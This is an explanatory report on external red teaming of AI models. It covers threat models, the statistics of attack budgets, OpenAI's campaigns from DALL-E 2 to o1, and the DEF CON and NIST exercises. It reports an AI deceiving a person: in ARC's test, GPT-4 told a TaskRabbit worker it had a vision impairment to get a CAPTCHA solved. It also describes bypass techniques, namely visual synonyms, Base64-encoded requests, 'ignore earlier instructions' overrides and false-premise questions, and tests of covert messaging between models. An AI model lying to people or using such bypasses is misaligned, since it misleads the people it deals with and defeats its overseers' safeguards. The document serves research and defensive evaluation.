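# External expert red teaming of AI systems: threat models, stated assumptions and what happens to the findings

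## What an external red-teaming engagement consists of

Red teaming means testing a plan, organisation or technology by attacking it as an opponent would. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, or the whole product in which the model runs. The testers try to make it do things its developer meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for a weapon or leaking private data. In external red teaming, the testers come from outside the developing company. They may be scientists, security researchers, members of the public, or staff of specialist firms or government institutes. An engagement is one agreed round of external testing, with its own scope, access, period and reporting terms.

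Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term's colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, which ran military simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, date the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s at the latest. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems. Cybersecurity teams have since developed written rules, profiles of real attackers and private reporting practices for red teaming. AI developers adopted the term later and use it more loosely. A 2023 US executive order defined the practice as a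 structured search for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. Feffer and colleagues objected that this definition does not specify who should test, with what resources, or what should happen to the results.

Developers also run internal red teams, which know the system and can work where trade secrets or legal concerns keep outsiders away. Outsiders bring knowledge the company may lack. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions regional politics, law and medicine. Outsiders also have less reason to overlook the product's flaws. But their independence is limited because the developer usually picks the testers and always controls access to an unreleased model.

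In an expert engagement, the organiser chooses testers for their knowledge, while an open call takes crowdworkers, conference visitors or entrants in a public contest. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises and found that this choice affected which risks the testers explored. Crowd teams worked under time limits, and some testers kept returning to risk areas that gave easy results. Experts had looser limits and explored risks in more depth, but the subjects they covered reflected who was on the team.

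Testing can be manual, where a person writes each input and judges each answer, or automated, where software (often another language model) generates the inputs and grades the outputs. Many developers combine the two. People find a new kind of failure, and software then generates similar examples to build a larger test set.

### The claim, the threat model and the access

An engagement needs a claim to test. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks developers to start by turning a rule for users into a requirement on the system. For example, "Users may not plan cyberattacks with this model" becomes "the safeguards must stop users from planning cyberattacks with it". A safeguard here is any protection against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, or account bans. Other claims concern what a model can do.

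The developer decides what to claim and, mostly, when to bring in outsiders. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says that member firms choose the timing and depth they expect to yield the most useful results.

The next step is the threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, with what skill, access and resources, to whom and by what route. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains its role with the example of a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears someone persuading a clerk to open the door. A team with the wrong equipment may fail to open the vault, which would falsely reassure the bank.

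AI researchers often skip defining a threat model. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, relay the criticism that work on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its own safety rules) often doesn't specify the attacker or consider that a web search might turn up the same material. They want the host organisation to set the threat model in written "rules of engagement" before testing begins, with advice from the red team. Similarly, OpenAI's staff set the first priorities, because they have seen the early results, and the outside experts then narrow or widen them.

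Take an invented chatbot that must not help anyone carry out one dangerous laboratory procedure. The company claims that a person without scientific training cannot get usable instructions from it. A threat model for that claim might look like this:

| Element | Invented threat model | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | One adult with no laboratory training and no programming experience, who can copy tricks from online forums | A trained chemist; a professional jailbreaker |
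| Access | An ordinary paid account on the web chat; after a ban, a new account takes a day to set up | The interface for software developers; a stolen copy of the model |
| Budget | $2,000 and two months of spare time, enough for 500 tries | An organised group with paid staff |
| Goal | A complete and correct set of instructions | Fragments that an expert could finish |
| Harm and route | Injury to people in a public place, after the attacker follows the instructions at home | Every other dangerous topic |

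A test built on this table gives no evidence about anything in the right-hand column. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable attacker, a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the project. The paper works through a "safety case" for a hypothetical developer, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, and lists what must be true for the testing to count as evidence. The test requests must resemble what attackers would really ask for. The safeguards tested must be no stronger than those that customers will meet. The testers must be more competent on average than the attackers they stand in for, and the model must behave under test as it does in use.

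Only the developer can confirm some of these conditions, such as which filters were running. Testers can refuse to sign off on a result until someone has written the conditions down.

The developer also decides what access testers get, which can range from an early model with no safeguards to the finished product. Clymer and colleagues say testers should have at least the access and information that attackers will have. If the company plans to publish a description of its filters at launch, the testers should read it first. Testers also need the host to grant them legal protection because, according to Sinha and colleagues, the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security research.

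### Testing and the record of each finding

Testers choose their own methods within the rules. In one set-up that Clymer and colleagues describe, specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests, and each tester tries to get them answered, in any order and any wording, splitting a request into parts if that helps. The tester submits the output that seems to answer each request, and a grader scores it from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the same model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours of effort.

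Account bans would keep interrupting such a test, so the developer in this example disables them. The tester is told when a ban would have occurred, and the test's elapsed time increases by the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. A separate team measures how long that takes.

The contractors in the example earn a flat wage plus a bonus for the risk they expose. They hold no shares in the company, because a tester who profits from the launch has a reason not to try very hard.

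For each finding, OpenAI asks its testers to record the inputs and outputs, the type of problem, and a severity rating with the reasoning behind it. For the invented chatbot, a useful record would also include the model version, the date, the account type and the number of tries that failed before one worked. The number of failed tries is easy to lose, but nobody can estimate a success rate without it.

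The tester proposes a severity rating, but the developer decides whether the behaviour breaks its policies and, if no policy applies, whether to write one. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. When they do, the company makes the final decision, which is one reason the written record should keep the tester's original rating.

### The private report, the fix, the retest and publication

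The testers first report their findings privately. In cybersecurity, according to Sinha and colleagues, the red team has to demonstrate the flaw and argue fairly for its severity, and the host has to work with them on a remedy. The wider custom is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed period. The delay protects users while the flaw is being fixed, and the deadline keeps a company from holding back the report indefinitely.

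More than one company may need to fix a flaw. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a method for extracting a model's training data. OpenAI patched the weakness after researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. The rules of engagement should therefore specify who informs other affected developers.

The developer is responsible for fixing the problems that the red team finds, and in AI the fix is often partial. A programmer can usually fix an ordinary software vulnerability with a small change to the code, but many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. For example, researchers have tried for over a decade to stop altered images from fooling image classifiers, with little progress. A developer may instead block the known version of an attack, add another filter, or make the attack slower and more expensive.

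Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each issue, rank it, mitigate it and verify that the fix causes no new problem. They call red teaming without this feedback loop "merely a performative exercise". Retesting with only the original input is a weak check because a filter may block that wording and nothing else, so testers need room to vary the attack. For the same reason, the hypothetical developer in the safety case does not train its safeguards on the red team's inputs, except through the routine patching it also applies to customers' inputs. OpenAI turns some findings into automated tests to rerun on later models, which can help fixes last.

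It is often unclear who orders the retest. Unless the rules reserve that decision for the testers, the developer decides whether to have one. Sinha and colleagues expect whoever handles the disclosure to keep the other side informed of its progress.

Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep searching for weaknesses after launch, because many more people are then looking for them and one may post a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that works across many harmful requests. In their proposal, the developer allows itself one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. They call this figure arbitrary, but they test it in a simulation with example numbers. In that simulation, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit after such a jailbreak appears. A month would be far too slow for a harm that an attacker could cause within days.

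The last step is publication, which the developer largely controls. It most often takes the form of a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release and reports its tests and safeguards. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, and in one of those three they released the full set of 38,961 attacks. Developers have good reason to withhold some findings, since others could reuse a working attack. That reason applies much less to the conditions of the test, such as who looked for the attack, for how long and on which version of the model, and a company can disclose these while keeping the attack itself secret.

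### What the attacker's budget does to the result

Suppose each try against the invented chatbot is a fresh conversation with an independent 0.5% chance of producing the forbidden instructions. If p is the chance per try, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That is about 5% for 10 tries and about 92% for 500, the budget in the table. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about how many times the attacker will try, since the model and safeguards are the same in both cases.

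Now suppose that the testers make 300 independent tries and every one fails. The usual way to read such a result is to ask how high the true success rate could be before 300 straight failures became implausible, meaning less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p of about 1%, which is the 95% upper bound. (Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer.)

An upper bound of 1% is consistent with the assumed rate of 0.5%. Against a chatbot with that rate, about 22% of teams making 300 tries would find nothing, and an attacker with 500 tries would still probably succeed. To show with the same confidence that this attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, the testers would need roughly 29,000 failures in a row. Hardly any team could do that by hand, which is a reason to automate the testing, provided that the software attacks as well as a person would.

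Real tries are seldom independent. Three hundred small variations on one trick may provide little more information than one try, while a tester who learns from each refusal gets better during the day. Bans, however, slow an attacker down. If the company closes an account after 10 suspicious tries, 500 tries take 50 accounts and about seven weeks of waiting, most of the attacker's two months.

The bound also holds only for attackers like those who did the testing. Three hundred failed attempts by novices are very weak evidence that a specialist would fail, and a universal jailbreak posted next month could raise the success rate from near zero to near 100%. Clymer and colleagues count skilled testers' hours, which avoids treating every attempt as equal, but the result still depends on who the testers were.

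### Reading "no serious flaw found"

The statement "Outside experts tested the chatbot and found no serious flaw" could describe three attempts or 300. To interpret it, a reader has to know which version the experts tested and when, which safeguards were on, and what the company counted as serious. The reader also has to know the testers' skills and incentives, what access they had, how many hours they spent, how many attempts they made, and what was out of scope. Most of these items appear in Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for organisers of red-teaming exercises.

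According to OpenAI's summary in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors disclose the system they tested, its tools and harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and retries during a test), their methods and resources, and the checks they made on their own results.

Changes to the product between the test and the release are also easy to overlook, and a finding about an earlier version may no longer hold after them. So is the testers' control over the text, including whether they saw the summary before it was published and whether they may publish their own.

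An informative statement about the invented chatbot might read: "In March, six professional jailbreakers with no stake in the company made 300 attempts on version 2.1 through the ordinary web chat, with filters on and account bans off. None of them got the complete instructions they sought for the procedure, but two got partial instructions. The company has since changed its filters, and nobody has repeated the test. The developer interface was out of scope."

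The testers were more skilled than the novice in the threat model and did not have to worry about bans, so in those respects the test was harder on the chatbot than real use would be. But they made 300 attempts, while the attacker in the threat model has 500, and the two partial answers suggest that the safeguards were closer to failing than a count of zero implies. It is still unknown whether the new filters would have stopped those two answers.

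## OpenAI's expert campaigns from DALL-E 2 to o1, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI ran external red-teaming campaigns for almost three years before it published a full account of its method. In February 2022 it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. One of their main suggestions, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI agreed and gave non-commercial access to about 400 employees, board members, and hand-picked academics and artists.

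OpenAI, which calls these engagements campaigns, then ran them for the language model GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023 and for the image generator DALL-E 3 in 2023. In 2024 it ran campaigns for GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, and the o1 family of models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Ahmad and colleagues based the method in their November 2024 white paper on these campaigns. OpenAI had already described most of them in system cards, so readers can compare the method with what the company reported at the time.

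### Choosing the risks and the testers

The paper says each area of testing should ideally start from a hypothesis that answers the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The weapons testing in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* shows why it matters who or what poses the risk. The risk was that GPT-4 would help someone develop or acquire nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons, with the public as the likely victims. The testers concluded that the model would be most useful to individuals and groups without formal scientific training.

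Such people already have search engines, so the testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search tools. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. But many of its answers were too vague to use, and longer ones contained more errors. The testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose.

OpenAI's staff set the first priorities by considering past policy problems, expected uses and early results. The white paper's appendix lists starting questions for sixteen areas, from law and medicine to persuasion. Many of these questions are only about what the model can do. The cybersecurity entry, for example, covers whether the model changes the speed, cost or expertise involved in an attack, but doesn't specify the attacker's skill or budget. Red teamers who start from such a question can find a worrying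 ability, but someone still has to specify an attacker before the finding can be used to estimate risk.

The areas OpenAI chooses to test then determine which people it chooses. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power or act on its own. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the o1 campaign covered jailbreaks, the planning of real-world attacks, the natural sciences and the model's ability to do AI research. Scientists also examined how well o1 could develop protocols for biological experiments.

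OpenAI began recruiting experts to red team GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged more than 50. According to the system card, most had higher degrees or industry experience, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this had probably affected how they tested the model on politics and values, and had favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already worry about.

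In 2023 OpenAI invited applications to a standing Red Teaming Network. It asked for expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, and favoured a spread of countries, backgrounds and languages. Technical skill was optional. A member might contribute as little as five hours a year. OpenAI paid members for their work on projects under non-disclosure agreements, and some of the work could stay confidential indefinitely. These confidentiality terms help explain why nearly everything the public knows about the campaigns comes from OpenAI. A tester who thought a system card had understated a finding might not have been free to say so.

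### What each kind of access can show

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, by how many of the safeguards are in place.

| What testers receive | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model without safeguards | Early abilities, in time to influence further training | How safe the product will be; its full abilities, because such a model is hard to use |
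| An unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold, and which abilities later training has added | How safe the finished product will be |
| An unreleased model with safeguards in both the model and the product around it | Whether filters and other product-level protections work | The effect of measures that may run only in the live service, such as detecting misuse and acting on it |
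| The released product | The protections and tools that users actually get | Any problem before users have had access |

In the GPT-4 campaign, the experts found it hard to get useful results from the base model, which had only been trained to predict text. OpenAI therefore gave them GPT-4-early, a version that followed instructions but had minimal safeguards. They also received later precursors of GPT-4-launch, the released version, with safeguards still under development. The GPT-4 system card dates adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch itself to 10 March 2023, and that testing was internal. The outside experts' findings therefore mostly describe versions that the public never used. The evidence that the launch version was safer comes largely from OpenAI's own measurements, including one showing that it was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

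Early access can also lead testers to underestimate a risk. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up another language model on a new server. In one task, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and told the worker it had a vision impairment.

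ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. But it could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task), and it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version with its own fine-tuning, but released the model without waiting for that test.

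### Instructions and the written record

OpenAI gives testers a description of the model and its safeguards, a guide to the interface, a list of priority risks and instructions for reporting their findings. In exploratory campaigns, the instructions are open-ended and testers pursue whatever looks promising. In structured campaigns, OpenAI may set the subjects, threat models and report format in advance.

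The interface testers use affects what they find. A programming interface (API) lets them send prompts in bulk, while the consumer product shows them what an ordinary user would see. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms that display several answers to the same prompt side by side. DALL-E 3's testers used both the API and ChatGPT, which in some cases had different protections and could give different results. The examples in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) come from ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what a developer using the API would have seen.

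Testers record each finding in a fixed format, which makes it easier to add to a test set later. The severity rating may be low, medium or high, or a number on a scale. OpenAI expects to need more detailed records as conversations get longer and models start to use tools.

The listed elements do not include the number of failed attempts, so no one can calculate a success rate from the records. OpenAI wrote in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, that red teaming alone does not quantify how likely a model is to produce harmful content or how severe the harm would be. Its experts aim to cover many risks rather than measure one, and their examples serve as "seeds" for a more thorough evaluation.

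### Three findings and what happened to them

DALL-E 2's testers found that visual synonyms could get past the defences against sexually explicit images. A visual synonym is a harmless word for something that looks like a forbidden thing, so a filter that checks only the words of a request will let it through. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system.

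*DALL·E 2*, in the newsletter year2049, summarised OpenAI's own account of the risks at the time of the limited preview, and these still included visual synonyms for violence and nudity. In May 2022, a month into the preview, Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that OpenAI had improved its text filters. The system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. These figures are little help in judging how often visual synonyms worked, because they leave out images that escaped detection.

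The early version of DALL-E 3 had the same weakness in 2023. This time OpenAI concluded that filtering requests was not enough and that the system needed several layers of protection. One was a new classifier that checked every finished image. This suits the flaw better, because the picture looks the same whatever words produced it. The card gives no success rate for visual synonyms against the launch version, so it is unclear how much the new layers reduced the problem.

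Testers found that GPT-4 could convert text into and out of encodings such as Base64, a common way of writing data in ordinary letters and digits. This ability is harmless in itself, but OpenAI followed up with evaluations of whether one model could encrypt or compress a message so that another could recover it. By 2023 its public collection of evaluations included a test of whether AI systems could pass secret messages without another system catching them.

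The ability also mattered for users' requests. Shane Jones, a software engineer, reported publicly that GPT-4 sometimes accepted encoded requests for images that it refused in plain English. OpenAI thanked Jones in a later addition to the GPT-4 card and said it was still researching how to make refusals consistent. In OpenAI's published account, the expert finding led to tests of what models might hide from people, while Jones, an outsider, pointed out that users might use encoding to get requests past the safeguards.

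GPT-4o's testers found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice, an ability that could be useful for fraud or impersonation. This was also a product defect, because the assistant is supposed to use one of a few preset voices. That gave OpenAI an unusually clear standard to test against. It built safeguards and evaluations that detect when the output departs from the preset voice, without anyone having to judge whether a reply is harmful. The testers' recordings covered many voices and accents, so the company could also use them to check whether the model performed and refused consistently for different speakers. Ahmad and colleagues give no figures for how often the imitation occurred or how often the detector misses it.

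### From a tester's prompt to a repeatable test

Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 uncovered gaps in three areas: images suited to misinformation, jailbreaks that produced sexually explicit content, and self-harm imagery. On misinformation, for instance, testers could make realistic pictures of events that never happened, and a change of visual style sometimes got around a refusal. OpenAI turned selected areas into automated evaluations. The white paper and the submission to NIST together describe the usual procedure:

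1. Staff check each finding against company policy, and may write a new policy or change how the model should behave.
2. They take the testers' prompts on a subject as a seed set.
3. A language model writes more prompts like them. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4.
4. People, usually experts in the subject, label a set of examples with the correct judgement. OpenAI calls this a "golden set".
5. A classifier grades each new response against a written rule.
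6. The company runs the same test on later versions and compares the results.

In ChatGPT, a language model writes the request that DALL-E 3 receives. The grader, a version of GPT-4, checked whether that language model had refused a forbidden prompt or rewritten it enough to comply with the policy. The test is quick because it needs no image, but this also means it cannot catch a harmless-looking request that leads to a forbidden picture, such as one that uses visual synonyms. OpenAI therefore needed separate tests on the images.

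The documents differ on where the test prompts came from. Ahmad and colleagues describe testers' prompts as the seeds, while the DALL·E 3 card lists data from early users and prompts written by GPT-4 as the two main sources. Both accounts could be true if GPT-4 worked from the testers' examples, but the card does not mention this, and it is hard to tell how much of the final test set originated with the experts.

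OpenAI tested how often the model produced pictures of public figures by running 500 GPT-4-written prompts that asked for them. With the early version, 2.5% of the resulting images showed a public figure, and with the launch version none did. If each prompt produced one image, zero in 500 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. OpenAI also ran 500 prompts from early users, chosen because they were likely to produce public figures. These prompts were closer to real use and asked for public figures less directly, yet about 0.7% of them still produced one with the launch version.

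Tests of the classifier for sexual images showed a similar gap. The card gives scores on a scale where 100 means the classifier ranks every sexual image above every innocent one, and 50 is no better than chance. On a test set labelled as red-team data, the first version scored 98.4 and the last scored 98.8. On data from early users, the score rose from 63.7 to 85.1. With the red-team set alone, OpenAI would have seen almost no problem and almost no improvement. Testers' examples can reveal a kind of failure, but a fixed set of them can be much easier to classify than data from later users.

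OpenAI included prompts from GPT-4's testers in the material it used to teach the model when to refuse. This is a sensible way to fix a problem, but if the same prompts later appear in a test, the model may pass only because it has learned those examples.

The procedure became routine, and OpenAI (2025) used it again for GPT-4o's image generator, turning thousands of manual adversarial conversations into automated evaluations and rerunning its safeguards on them. It measured whether the system produced anything that broke OpenAI's policies and whether it refused requests it should have accepted. The second measure is necessary because a system that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

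### What the GPT-4 system card disclosed

The white paper lists four kinds of detail that a developer "might choose to disclose" about the scope, assumptions and criteria of its testing. The GPT-4 card, published twenty months earlier, gives some information on all four.

| Detail in the white paper's list | What the GPT-4 card gave |
|---|---|
| Which versions testers used, and when | Two named versions and the month when recruiting began, but often no indication of which version an expert finding came from |
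| Categories of testing | Twelve risk areas, with image input and custom fine-tuning out of scope |
| Testers' backgrounds and focus | Their fields, 41 names and an account of the biases in their selection, but not who tested what |
| Examples that influenced decisions | Prompts with answers from the early and launch versions side by side, which OpenAI described as "cherry picked" |

In some respects the card went further than the later list. It stated what ARC could not do and explained why this weakened the result. It also included an awkward detail from a chemistry test. An expert connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the literature, planning a synthesis and checking suppliers, and the system started from a harmless leukaemia drug and found alternative compounds for sale. When the expert tried to buy one, the supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived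 at the expert's home, and OpenAI wrote that it did not know why.

But the card does not give the experts' hours or number of attempts, and the white paper's list includes neither. A developer could disclose everything Ahmad and colleagues suggest and readers still couldn't tell whether the search was brief or long. The list seems to describe what OpenAI already did, and the word "might" makes even those disclosures optional.

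### Two criticisms and the paper's own limits

Feffer and colleagues had made a similar complaint earlier in 2024. Besides faulting the US definition of red teaming, they found in their review that organisers disagreed about the purpose and scope of the exercises and about what to report or fix afterwards. In their subtitle, they asked whether the practice was a "silver bullet or security theater", where security theater means a show of protection that protects nobody. Majumdar and colleagues also point to the lack of agreed scope and criteria for judging results.

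Ahmad and colleagues cite the review and thank Michael Feffer for comments. Their paper addresses part of the criticism by describing how one company decides on scope, access and records, so an outsider can now ask whether a given campaign followed those steps. It does not set a minimum that any campaign must meet or report.

Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red teams more broadly for concentrating on flaws in a model and neglecting the system around it, including the people who use it and the organisation that runs it. They divide a system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and want red teams to ask critical questions at each. At inception, a red team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all. They think a company that brings in testers only after it has built something misunderstands the purpose of red teaming.

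OpenAI's record contradicts some of this. Its submission to NIST describes testing filters, monitoring and user interfaces as well as models. OpenAI sometimes tested new products that contained no new model, such as GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT. The DALL-E 2 testers also influenced a decision about release, which goes beyond finding flaws in the model. But the criticism about timing holds. All four kinds of access in the white paper involve a model that already exists, so the testers arrive too late to question whether to build it.

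The authors themselves acknowledge several limits. A campaign tests a product at one point in time, and the product then changes. Campaigns are too expensive for many smaller organisations. Testers may suffer from repeated exposure to harmful material, and a leaked finding can help an attacker. Testers may also gain a commercial or research advantage from seeing a model early.

The most serious limit is that, as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and a severity rating is only as reliable as that judgement. In the paper, OpenAI hopes that automated red teaming will relieve some of the burden, though it acknowledged at the time that automated methods tended to repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that did not work.

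The paper's conclusion adds that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it finds. A threshold would set in advance which result should delay or prevent a release. In these campaigns OpenAI could choose whether to follow outside advice. It accepted the DALL-E 2 testers' suggestion of a limited release. Before GPT-4's launch, it asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity might affect competition between AI developers. They predicted that delaying a further six months would reduce the pressure to race, but OpenAI released the model in March 2023. No outside rule required OpenAI to explain that decision, though it may have had good reasons for it.

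Setting a threshold is also a scientific problem. OpenAI told NIST that a study with biology experts and students had found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit in gathering information about biological threats, too small to be conclusive. It added that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would significantly increase the danger. The 2024 white paper did not propose a threshold or a body to set one. Government institutes have since tested OpenAI's safeguards repeatedly, and in 2026 the company made agreements with outside assessors.

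## Open exercises at DEF CON and NIST, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI chose the testers for its campaigns, but almost anyone could try to take part in three exercises held in 2023 and 2024. The first was a contest in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, with models from eight companies. The second took place at the same convention a year later, where the makers of a single model judged reports of its flaws on site. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the third in autumn 2024 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the report on its final round never came out.

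### Eight unnamed models in 2023

AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that hosts events at DEF CON, began planning the first contest, the Generative Red Team Challenge, in 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, people started posting its failures online. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the AI companies' lawyers and communications staff thought the organisers wanted to do the same, and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel. A trial with students in March and support from the White House brought the companies back. The final agreement kept the models anonymous and delayed disclosure until six months after the event.

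The organisers announced the turnout in a Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each participant had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible. Participants and models exchanged 164,208 messages, about 73 per person. Half were the models' replies, so the average participant wrote fewer than 40 prompts.

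The organisers based the challenges on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public. Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list all 21 challenges. Some were about security, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to make the tester an administrator of a fictional company's network. In a larger group, testers tried to get false information about law, politics, economics, geography or a living person. In others, they tried to get the model to treat some people as less valuable, excuse human rights violations, claim to be human or explain how to spy on someone. None of the challenges involved weapons. The organisers wanted challenges suitable for the many teenagers at DEF CON, and they had dropped image generators because disturbing pictures affect people more than text does.

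For the credit card and administrator challenges, the threat was someone trying to steal data or gain access. The misinformation challenges didn't require an attacker, since an ordinary user could be harmed by believing a false answer about taxes or voting. None of the challenge descriptions specified an attacker's skill or budget. In practice, anyone who queued for a seat could act as the attacker for 50 minutes.

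Participants who thought they had completed a challenge submitted the conversation. If it passed a first check, a panel of independent judges reviewed it and awarded points. At a rehearsal in July, AI Village had learned that one person could do the first check, but that final grading needed several people because a single grader lacked the cultural background to judge some submissions. At DEF CON, participants submitted 6,384 conversations, of which 2,702 (42%) were successful. The organisers reported 45.39% in their slides without explaining the difference.

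The slides also show how many conversations each challenge attracted. *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, a Washington Post article on ITPro Today, gives success rates for some of the challenges.

| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Get a sum wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
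| Grant administrator rights | 1,378 | More than half |
| Assert that an invented place exists | 1,069 | 61% |
| Treat a group of people as less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |

People submitted only conversations that they believed had succeeded, so 76% means that the judges agreed with about three in four claims of a wrong sum. It doesn't measure how often a chatbot gets sums wrong. Dividing the successes by all 17,469 conversations gives about 15%, but that isn't a failure rate for ordinary use either, because these testers were trying to cause failures. The credit card challenge attracted twelve times as many conversations as the one on inconsistent treatment. The 40% for inconsistent treatment is based on fewer than 191 submissions, unless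 people submitted some conversations twice.

### What the transparency report and dataset added

The organisers published a transparency report in April 2024, two months later than planned. Its five authors included employees of Google and Cohere, two of the companies whose models were tested. They described their analysis as independent, but all the partners, including the companies, received the report for review before publication. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the report's executive summary.

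The analysis sorted the challenges into factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity, and looked at how people had succeeded. Telling the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions, an old trick, failed in all 580 attempts. If those attempts had been independent and all on one model, the 95% upper bound on the trick's success rate would be about 0.5%. They were spread over several models, so the rate for any one model could be higher.

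Asking a question with a false claim built into it worked much better. One participant asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and the chatbot described the country's large reserves of ore. An ordinary user can make the same mistake without meaning to test anything. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author who had led the design of the challenges, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe. This is probably the contest's most useful finding, and it came from conversations that resembled normal use.

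Anonymity had persuaded the companies to take part, but it also limited the report. The conversations had no company labels, so a customer could not find out whose chatbot had given away the credit card number. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied a model with extra safety layers, so an average over all of them does not describe any product that anyone could use.

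The organisers planned to give the companies the data so they could improve their models, according to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), an account by a White House official. The executive summary does not mention any fixes by the companies, and without labels outsiders could not check for them.

The dataset was a more lasting result. The paper calls it the largest "semi-public" collection of long conversations with several models, and suggests that developers use it as a benchmark, for example to measure refusals. That would allow a kind of retest, though only with prompts that had worked on models from 2023.

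### Documented purpose as the standard in 2024

For the second DEF CON contest, AI Village and its partners changed what testers had to prove. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people produced 200 "flaw reports" on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. It is a vendor's account, though a frank one, because its authors include staff who judged the reports.

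McGregor and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. They use this standard because language models give varying answers and sometimes fail even when they work as designed. They mention two cases in which lawyers gave courts legal citations that a chatbot had invented. Nobody had attacked the chatbots, but the false citations still harmed clients and courts. Deciding whether such an answer falls within a known failure rate or points to a deeper problem requires a statement of what the model is for and how well it should perform.

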